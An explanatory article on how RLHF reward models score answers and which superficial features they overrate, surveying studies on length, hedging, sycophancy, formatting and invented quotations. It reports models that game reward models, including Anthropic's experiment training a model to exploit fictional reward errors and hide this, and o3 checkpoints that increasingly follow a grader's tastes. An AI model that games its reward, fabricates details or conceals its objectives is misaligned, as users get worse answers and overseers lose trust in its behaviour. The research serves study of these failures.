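# How language models exploit the errors of learned reward models, from padded answers to unrequested movie recommendations

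## How a reward model scores answers and how a policy can exploit it

Developers train most chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model has learned from people's choices between answers to predict which ones people will like. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Some of the reward model's mistakes are systematic, so the chatbot can end up producing the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

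A language model asked who directed *Casablanca* and when it came out might correctly answer Michael Curtiz and 1942, then recommend two other wartime dramas that the user didn't request. For the experiment in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, including a preference for answers that end with film recommendations, and taught a language model that real reward models make them. Because the errors are fictional, the list is not evidence about any reward model in use. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and published a conversation in which the assistant explained photosynthesis and then recommended two documentaries. When the user remarked that the documentaries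 felt tacked on, a version of the model that had not yet been trained in concealment replied that reward models prefer answers ending with movie recommendations.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five real reward models and found that the length of an answer affected its score in all of them. An older model rewarded padding, while several newer ones penalised it.

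### From people's choices to a score

Training a language model with a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that can already hold a conversation, because a raw language model only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Developers first train a raw model to imitate good answers, which teaches it to reply to a question and stop.

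The model then writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. These replies form a preference pair. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose recipe became standard, used about 33,000 prompts for this step and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. Comparisons suit qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as warmth or tone, and Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style.

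Next, the developers fit the reward model to the choices. It is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. That number is a score for the whole answer, and it doesn't show whether the score came from the accuracy, the friendly tone or the bullet points.

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the scores r_A and r_B are the logarithms of those strengths, the rule becomes:

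P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. When the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; when it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs. Using any feature that helps tell chosen answers from rejected ones will lower the loss, whether or not people chose the answers for that feature.

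The formula also helps show how large a measured error is. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model that then ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models. They compared ordinary answers with copies that had three spaces between words. On questions about the assistant's political opinions, the triple-spaced copies scored 0.41 higher on average in one round of their search for biases. The formula predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring of two answers 0.41 apart 60 percent of the time. The AI judge used in place of people chose the triple-spaced copy in about 3 percent of pairs.

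### From a score to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy. In the last stage of RLHF, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the words of the higher-scoring answers more probable. The process then repeats with new prompts. No person reads these answers as they are produced. The reward model stands in for the people whose choices it was fitted to, even on kinds of answer that none of them saw.

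Left to itself, this process would carry the policy wherever the score rises, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. They keep a copy of the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and train the policy to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it here, one divides the probability of each of the policy's answers under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers.

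Before training, developers choose the number β, which sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from its starting point. In Lambert's description, a larger β keeps the policy closer to that point but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

Suppose the reference model would put triple spaces in one answer out of a thousand, and a policy switched to using them every time while changing nothing else. Its divergence from the reference model would be the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.69, more than the measured reward gain of 0.41 from triple spaces. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.35, slightly less than the gain. A change that users would welcome gets the same penalty as an absurd one with the same divergence, so a developer cannot set β to block only the bad changes.

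Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. This method is simpler, but the policy can still learn whatever superficial features distinguish the preferred answers.

### Reward models beside other graders in 2026

RLHF was central to training the first ChatGPT. Lambert now treats it as one part of a longer process, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside two newer sources of reward. The first is an automatic check, used mostly for mathematics and code, in which a program compares the result with a known solution. The second is a rubric, which is a list of written criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and a formula combines the marks into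 a single reward. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks that no program can check, but they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

Developers mix these sources. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, which Lambert considers the clearest published account of how to train a reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines checkable reasoning problems with reward models fitted to preferences. The companies behind the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell how much of it still relies on learned reward models.

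An AI judge with a rubric can also favor padded answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred a rubric-trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs on research questions. Those answers passed a test for redundancy at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the model before training. The rubric-trained model's science answers had also become more complete. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked them higher despite their extra length and another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not, so part of the disagreement is about what makes a good answer.

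### An error, a habit and a known error

A reward model is biased when it consistently scores some feature higher or lower than the people it stands in for would. The bias is a property of the reward model alone, and the results on length show that it can run in either direction. Reward hacking happens during training, when the policy earns a high score in a way the designers did not want. Fein and colleagues describe it as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward and, as a result, performing poorly on the true reward.

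The word quirk is looser and means an odd, recurring habit of the policy, such as adding chocolate to a sushi recipe, an example from Anthropic's experiment. The word doesn't imply a particular cause. A policy might have the habit because a reward model gave it high scores, or because it was common in the texts the policy learned to imitate.

With these terms it becomes possible to separate three situations that discussions of reward hacking often run together.

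In the simplest case, researchers have shown only that a reward model has an error. Wang and colleagues found the effect of triple spaces by scoring edited answers, without training a policy on the scores. Their measurement doesn't show whether a policy trained against Skywork-V2-8B would start using triple spaces. That would depend on how often the policy produced them to begin with, on β, and on what else raised the score.

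A policy can also drift into a habit that the reward model mistakenly rewards. Some of its answers happen to flatter the user more than others. Those score slightly higher, so the update makes flattery slightly more probable, and the next batch of answers contains more of it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, develops this way because the reward model learns to associate agreement with approval, and training against it amplifies agreement in the policy. This can happen without the policy having any information about reward models.

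A policy can also exploit an error knowingly, meaning that it can state the error when asked and changes its answers to fit. To create such a policy, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents describing the 52 fictional errors, then trained it further to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that this further training had left out. The researchers call the resulting disposition reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. The model acts on this belief even when it is false, as it was in this experiment. A film recommendation at the end of an answer may therefore reflect a real error in a reward model, or only the policy's false belief that one exists.

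A single answer is rarely enough to tell whether a habit came from drift or from information about what graders like. If the policy uses that information, its answers should change when the information changes. There is no reason to expect this from a policy that has merely drifted.

To test this, researchers at OpenAI took several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of each on machine-written documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain style of code and an opposing authority that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measured how far the model followed the grader's preference over the authority's. Later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did. The documents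 supplied the information about what the grader liked, but the growing tendency to act on it came from the run itself, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

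## Which superficial features real reward models overrate

Reward models generally give longer answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and found a positive rank correlation between score and length in each. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that the scores put the answers in exact order of length. Such a correlation doesn't show an error, because longer answers often contain more of what the user needed and may deserve their higher scores.

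Researchers test whether a feature such as length itself raises the score by comparing two versions of one answer, called a counterfactual pair. Both versions reply to the same prompt with the same facts in the same tone, and they differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. For example, only one of them might have bold type or a cheerful closing phrase.

### Measuring a bias with edited answers

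The average difference in score over many such pairs is the feature's bias strength. For a reward model R and a feature A, Wang and colleagues define it as:

R(A) = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here x is a user's prompt, y₁ is the version of the answer with the feature, and y₀ is the version without it. The average covers many prompts and the pairs of answers for each prompt. A strength of zero means the feature doesn't change the score on average, though it may raise some scores and lower others.

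A feature can have a positive strength without being a bias. If an edit adds a missing step to a proof, a good reward model should score the edited version higher. Wang and colleagues therefore also show both versions to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than asking people. J(A) is the judge's win rate for the version with the feature, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The feature counts as a bias only if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

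This definition covers only features that a reward model overrates. It would not cover a reward model that wrongly penalizes honest doubt, unless someone listed the absence of doubt as a feature.

A simpler method, which needs no editing, is to sample many answers and compare the average score of those that have the feature with the average of those that don't. Wang and colleagues decided against it because a rare feature would take too many samples. When they checked ordinary answers for triple spaces between words, they found none. The two groups would also differ in other ways, which is the same problem that affects the correlations with length.

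One weakness of editing is that it is hard to change a single feature of an answer and nothing else. Bold type can be added cleanly, but an invented quotation also makes an answer longer and more assured. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting model to make minimal edits and to preserve length and tone. For their final tests they used three rewriters from different companies, because an effect common to all three is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. The rewriters added the intended feature in more than 90 percent of cases for 16 of the 17 features in the final test, and in 77 percent of cases for the other.

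The version without the feature, however, was the original answer. Only one half of each pair had gone through a rewriter, so any general preference for the rewriters' prose would be counted as a preference for the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) avoids this problem in its instructions for testing vagueness, which have a model write both a broad, general version of an answer and a concrete version of about the same length. Both versions are therefore machine-edited, and length can't explain the difference between them.

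*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices instead of an AI judge. For each reward model, it takes 50 preference pairs and proposes explanations for the scores. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model's ranking differed from a person's choice and if editing the feature the explanation names, in both directions, confirmed its effect on the score. This ties each bias to a real human preference. However, the person was comparing two whole answers and may have rejected one for a reason other than that feature.

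### Searching for biases that nobody had listed

Earlier work mostly tested features that somebody already suspected. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites them for the observation that reward models often give long answers high scores however helpful they are, and includes the number of paragraphs among its own five style features. Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in five AI assistants. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI* (2026), they found it in all five and found that human preference data tended to favour answers matching the user's views over accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues later tested formatting and reported that a Bradley–Terry reward model strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured emojis and exclamations.

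A list like this can't include an error no one has thought of. Wang and colleagues wanted to find such errors automatically, using only a reward model's input text and output score.

The researchers began with 20 handwritten topics, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, language models made up situations and wrote prompts a user in each situation might send. The researchers kept the topics separate because a reward model may favour a feature in one kind of conversation but not in others.

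Six open language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The researchers then reversed the scores, so that the highest-scoring answers looked like the worst. Another language model received several answers to the same prompt, with the reversed scores, and proposed features that might explain the differences. Reversing the scores steered the proposals towards features that people might dislike. The instructions didn't mention reward-model biases, since the proposing model might otherwise have repeated the ones already in the literature.

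After merging similar proposals, the researchers had 64 candidate features for a topic. They then put the candidates through several rounds of testing and variation:

1. A rewriter adds each candidate feature to a batch of answers.
2. The reward model scores both versions, and the search discards the candidates with the lowest bias strength.
3. The judge compares the versions for the remaining candidates, and the search discards those that the judge likes most.
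4. The search keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of candidates that no other candidate beats on both counts, a higher reward and a lower judge win rate.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the next round tests them alongside their parents.

Wang and colleagues tested the final candidates on new prompts with all three rewriters. They tightened the threshold for statistical significance to allow for the number of candidates, then removed duplicates and features that people might not mind. They ran a last test of the remaining candidates on prompts that the search had never used.

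Varying the candidates over several rounds seems to have helped. The researchers compared three versions of the search, each of which tested 320 features in total. The version with five rounds found the strongest and most varied biases, the version with three rounds came second, and the version that proposed all 320 features at once did worst. The researchers ran each version only once, so the ranking is tentative.

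### What the search found

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B). The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the last test, 10 of the candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The triple-space feature began with a typo in one of the sampled answers to questions about politics, which led the proposing model to suggest minor spelling errors as a feature. The reward model lowered the score for these by 0.40, so it was not biased toward them. The next variation, repeated words, lowered the score by 0.76. Extra spacing between words then raised it by 0.91, and the judge preferred the extra spacing in 22 percent of pairs. The last variation, triple spaces, raised the score by only 0.41, but the judge preferred it in just 3 percent of pairs, as reported above.

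These figures come from small batches of 16 or 32 prompts. The researchers later scored triple spaces on 240 prompts from each topic. The effect appeared more often than not when the prompt was conversational and called for plain text.

The search found a more worrying bias in questions about plausible events that had never happened. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with short quotations attributed to a named official or agency. In one pair, a user asked whether a video game patch had quietly enabled play between consoles and PCs. In the original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify this. The rewritten version added a made-up denial from the game's studio.

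Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotations were one case of a broader feature, so they wrote a description of it by hand and tested specific invented details that are subtly false. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, about six times the effect of triple spaces. For a gap of that size, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the answer with invented details 93 percent of the time, but the judge chose it in about 16 percent of pairs.

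Of the seven formatting features tested, the reward model favoured only bold text on 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets. On 64 requests for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which may be reasonable, since lists suit instructions.

Some candidates failed the last test, which requires the judge to prefer replies without the feature. For example, ending a reply about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with all three rewriters. By the formula, people should prefer the version with the phrase roughly 72 percent of the time. The judge showed no preference, with a win rate of exactly 0.50, so the phrase didn't qualify as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition. But if people are also indifferent, the reward model does overrate the phrase. The test prevents false alarms, but it also excludes harmless filler that earns an undeserved reward.

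The results sometimes differed more between rewriters. Another candidate feature, a false claim to have run a search followed by the supposed findings, raised the score by 2.68 when GPT-5-mini did the rewrite but by only 0.19 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The two models evidently made quite different edits from the same short description, and an average over the rewriters hides this.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the whole list. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little because they considered the features plainly undesirable. That is easier to accept for triple spaces than for another candidate, suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory might speak to a mental health professional. The prompts were synthetic, and real users may ask different things. The search found no candidates for thirteen topics and may have missed something there.

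The cost of running the judge also restricted the study to one family of reward models, and biases don't necessarily carry over from one to another. For example, in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered each of 1,000 prompts twice with similar content, but only one of the two answers contained the keyword "AI". A reward model trained for that paper gave answers with the keyword an average score of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9 percent of pairs. Skywork-Reward and three other outside reward models gave answers with the keyword lower average scores than those without it, and more often favoured the answer without it.

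### Length, doubt and agreement in five reward models

Fein and colleagues measured known types of bias in five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family: the one Wang and colleagues studied and two built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. Most of the tests use questions with a known right answer, so they don't need a judge to decide which reply is better.

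To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct solution that averaged 477 words. They recorded how often a reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. Padding doesn't change whether a solution is right, so an unbiased model should do this equally often for both.

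The table gives the results of Fein and colleagues for length beside those for hedging and agreement.

| Reward model | Scores short correct solution above wrong one | Scores padded correct solution above wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
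| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-V2-8B, Llama 3.1 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

With solutions of similar length, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance. It appeared to do much better when the correct solution was also much longer, which suggests that it was responding mostly to length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was much longer. Padding the correct solution lowered the AllenAI model's score by 25 points, to near chance.

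On RewardBench 2, by contrast, the newer models also gave longer answers higher scores. The results probably differ because longer ordinary answers tend to contain more content, while the padding in the mathematics test added words to a solution that was already complete. Consistent with this, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that reward rises with length when the extra text carries information, and that the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

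Training depends on how a reward model ranks several answers to the same prompt, and there the link with length was weaker. Fein and colleagues scored 64 candidate answers to each of 512 general prompts and found that the correlations between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value. The DeBERTa model scores longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing, but the newer models do so mainly across answers to different questions.

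The test for doubt put a short hedge in front of an answer: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to answer the question should rank the possible replies in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

Under this ranking, a reward model can score a plain correct answer above a hedged one, but it shouldn't score a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. All five models often did. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Skywork-V2-8B did especially badly on multiple-choice mathematics, where it scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time.

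When both replies were wrong, the one that admitted doubt still usually scored lower. On the same mathematics questions, Skywork-V2-8B scored the hedged reply higher in only 0.7 percent of cases. The one exception was AllenAI's model, which scored the hedged reply higher 62.6 percent of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers.

Skywork-V2-8B penalized hedging almost as consistently on questions it got wrong as on questions it got right. On the mathematics questions where it ranked the answers wrongly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version every time.

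In a related test, the researchers appended a label reading low, medium or high confidence. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" best on questions it answers correctly and "low" best on the others. The correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, the highest of the five models, and near zero for the DeBERTa model. Earlier work by Leng and colleagues, which *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites, used numbers instead of labels and found that stating higher confidence raised the score of an otherwise identical answer.

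To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions for which each reward model already gave the correct option the highest score. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models often scored agreement with the user above the correct reply, at rates ranging from 23.7 percent for the larger Qwen-based model to 63.3 percent for the DeBERTa model.

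The results also varied by subject. Skywork-V2-8B favored the user's wrong answer on 51 percent of the mathematics questions but on only 11.7 percent of those from PlausibleQA, so an average over question sets can make a reward model look safer than it would be for a particular use. The test also covers only one kind of sycophancy, agreement about a factual answer, and not flattery or excessive praise for the user's work.

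### The order of options and familiar prose

A reward model's scores can depend on the order in which a question lists its possible answers. Fein and colleagues tested this by changing only that order. The correct reply stayed the same, so its score relative to the wrong ones should not have changed. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The difference was 1.8 points on general-knowledge questions and zero on a third set.

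The four newer models tended to do better when the correct option came first, while the DeBERTa model favoured the last. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options gave similar results, though the effects were large in mathematics and often small elsewhere. Most chatbot conversations don't contain a list of options, so this bias probably affects fewer answers than the one against hedging. When a prompt does list options, a policy could earn reward for picking one by its position.

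The researchers also asked whether reward models favour prose that resembles the output of particular language models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers to real users' prompts was under ten language models. Because some text is easy for any model to predict, they subtracted from each model's result the median for the other nine. They then compared this difference, which measures how much more typical an answer was of one model than of the rest, with the reward.

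The correlations were weak but statistically significant, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value for the five reward models. For individual language models, they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squared, they correspond to roughly 1 percent of the variation in the ranking of rewards on average, and 4 to 16 percent in the strongest cases.

This evidence is less direct than the rest because nobody rewrote an answer from one model's style into another's. An answer typical of a good model may be a better answer. But if the effect is real, it complicates the counterfactual method, because every rewriter is also a language model with its own style. Fein and colleagues also tried a simple correction, which worked much better for length, hedging and option order than for sycophancy or style.

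### Scoring every possible one-word answer

When an answer is short enough, researchers can test every alternative instead of rewriting it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens each, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.

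Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, gave high scores to "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own), and ranked slurs and words for violence last. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was second from last.

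To compare reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. The researchers used a correlation based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, which means they agreed on about 78 pairs in 100, ignoring ties. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, or about 65 pairs in 100, where chance would give 50.

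Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics. The users' favourite, "Universe", ranked 320th on average among the models. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training to avoid harmful answers leads reward models to give lower scores to words for certain groups even in harmless contexts.

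They also found signs that common words get higher scores than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then remained significant in only two of the ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, but in eight when it asked for the worst. A 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, uses the same exhaustive search to trace differences in reward models' values to the language models they are built on.

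The comparison with people is limited because the website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context. A chatbot also rarely has to answer in one word, and these rankings don't show what a policy would learn to write. But all ten models came from the upper part of a public leaderboard, so the rankings do show that it's risky to assume one reward model can replace another just because both do well on the same benchmark.

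### Unrequested recommendations

None of these measurements covers the film recommendations from the invented list. The list, which *Diff Mining* (2026) reprints, also includes supposed preferences for redundant HTML tags and against semicolons in JavaScript. Researchers who work with the list have said that real reward models penalise its quirks. No known published test adds an unrequested recommendation to ordinary answers and compares the scores a real reward model gives with and without it.

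The closest evidence on whether reward models overrate unrequested additions is mixed. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores for several replies to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" alone scored highest, and adding the true statement that the city is also known as The Eternal City lowered the score. This result comes from a single question and a reward model trained by an unusual method. By contrast, Skywork-V2-8B gave extra points for "Hope this helps!", which was also unrequested. Wang and colleagues' candidates include other additions, such as offering a silent version of each idea for a TikTok video, but these relate to the user's request.

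*From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a reward model that consistently gave high scores to generic suggestions, whatever the user had asked about. That model was built to score suggestions for a user's next query, so its errors don't show that a general reward model would overrate an explanation of photosynthesis that ends with a movie recommendation.

The absence of film recommendations from Wang and colleagues' results is also weak evidence that reward models don't overrate them. They tested their search by planting artificial biases in a reward model, and the proposing model found a planted feature most reliably when some of the sampled answers had it and others didn't. Ordinary answers to questions about Python or politics almost never end with a film recommendation, so the search would have had little chance to propose one. A simple, direct test would be to append the recommendation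 to a few hundred ordinary answers, score both versions with several reward models, and ask people which version they prefer.

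## Why reward models learn these biases

A reward model may favour bold text because the people who chose between its training answers liked bold text. Or they may have preferred certain answers for their content, and those answers happened to contain more bold text. In the first case, the model isn't biased in the sense used so far, since its scores match the raters' preferences, though its developers may still dislike the result. In the second case, favouring bold text is an error, and the model will go on rewarding it even when the content is bad.

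If people really prefer a feature, collecting more pairs from them will only confirm that preference, so a developer who objects to it must ask other people or overrule some of the choices. If the reward model has instead mistakenly learned to reward a feature because it usually accompanies qualities people like, the developer can correct this without overruling anyone, by collecting pairs in which the feature appears without those qualities, or the qualities without the feature.

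### What people chose

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven collections of preference pairs for features that separate chosen answers from rejected ones. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems. For each remaining pair, they turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits such numbers into parts people can try to interpret, to find 32 recurring differences in each collection. A typical pair contained about four of them.

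A language model read five pairs in which a difference was strong and described that difference in words. To check the description, a second model used it to label other pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions whose labels didn't match. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

These few features account for much of what a reward model can learn from such data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, predictions based on these features averaged 0.67, while reward models trained on the pairs averaged 0.77.

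Raters consistently favoured direct answers and structured formatting. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, an answer's chance of winning was 19 percentage points higher when only it had headings, lists and bold text than when only the other answer did. This corresponds to the formatted answer winning roughly 60 percent of such pairs. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points did 48 percentage points worse.

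At least part of this reflects real differences in taste. The Community Alignment dataset records who made each choice, and Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 percent of its raters prefer paragraphs, unlike the majority. They used up to 16 of a rater's conversations to learn how strongly that person cared about lists. This improved predictions of the same person's other choices by a small but statistically significant amount, 1.1 percent at most. A reward model that scores a response the same way for everyone will mispredict the minority's preferences, however well it fits the data.

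Some preferences that raters really hold are undesirable. The strongest effect on LMArena was a dislike of refusals, which did 31 points worse. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Raters for HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, leaned the other way, and answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests did 14 points worse.

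To test whether such choices shape a reward model, the researchers trained one on LMArena's pairs and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It picked the right answer 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They then reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 percent, while its accuracy on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. Only the labels had changed, so this is strong evidence that a reward model's preferences can come from its preference data. But the original reward model had followed its raters' choices, so the experiment corrected those choices rather than an error by the model.

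A more likely source of mistakes is the treatment of sustainability in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasised it did 34 points worse. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in a reply to someone who wants to cut household waste. The researchers warn of this possibility but didn't test a reward model for it.

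Reward models may have learned to penalise uncertainty in a similar way. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse than direct ones. The raters may have rejected them because they contained no answer, but a reward model could learn from those choices to penalise uncertainty itself. That would fit the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their reward models, and Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. Nobody has traced the penalty in those five models to a particular dataset.

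Several features help an answer win in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lower it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users also prefer a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment's raters dislike it. Developers often mix datasets like these. If a feature wins 60 percent of its pairs in one dataset and 40 percent in another of the same size, the reward model gives it an average bonus of zero, unless it can infer from the prompt which group of raters to imitate.

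All these figures are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, so they can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. A reward model can learn the feature whether or not it caused the choice.

### Patterns in a benchmark

The correlation between formatting and preference also changes direction within a single benchmark. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in RewardBench 2 and write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. They kept a pattern if it correlated with chosen or rejected answers in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

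The table shows some of the results. An odds ratio of 6.4 means that an answer's odds of being rejected are 6.4 times as high with the pattern as without it.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the answer | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected answers | 6.1 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen answers | 2.8 |
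| Ties | Bulleted list of under ten words | Chosen answers | 4.4 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected answers | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen answers | 22.7 |

Ravuru and Srivastava call these patterns spurious, but some may help make an answer correct. Among the safety questions, a refusal in reply to a prompt about personal information had an odds ratio of 161, and refusing is often the correct response to such a prompt. Rewarding the stock phrase in the mathematics answers is harder to justify, since it can introduce a wrong solution as easily as a right one. In the part that tests precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

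RewardBench 2 tests reward models, so its patterns don't explain where a reward model got its biases. They do affect how to interpret a good result, because a reward model that gave every long answer a low score would gain marks on Focus without assessing the answers' content. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model on these questions, so whether any model uses the patterns is unknown.

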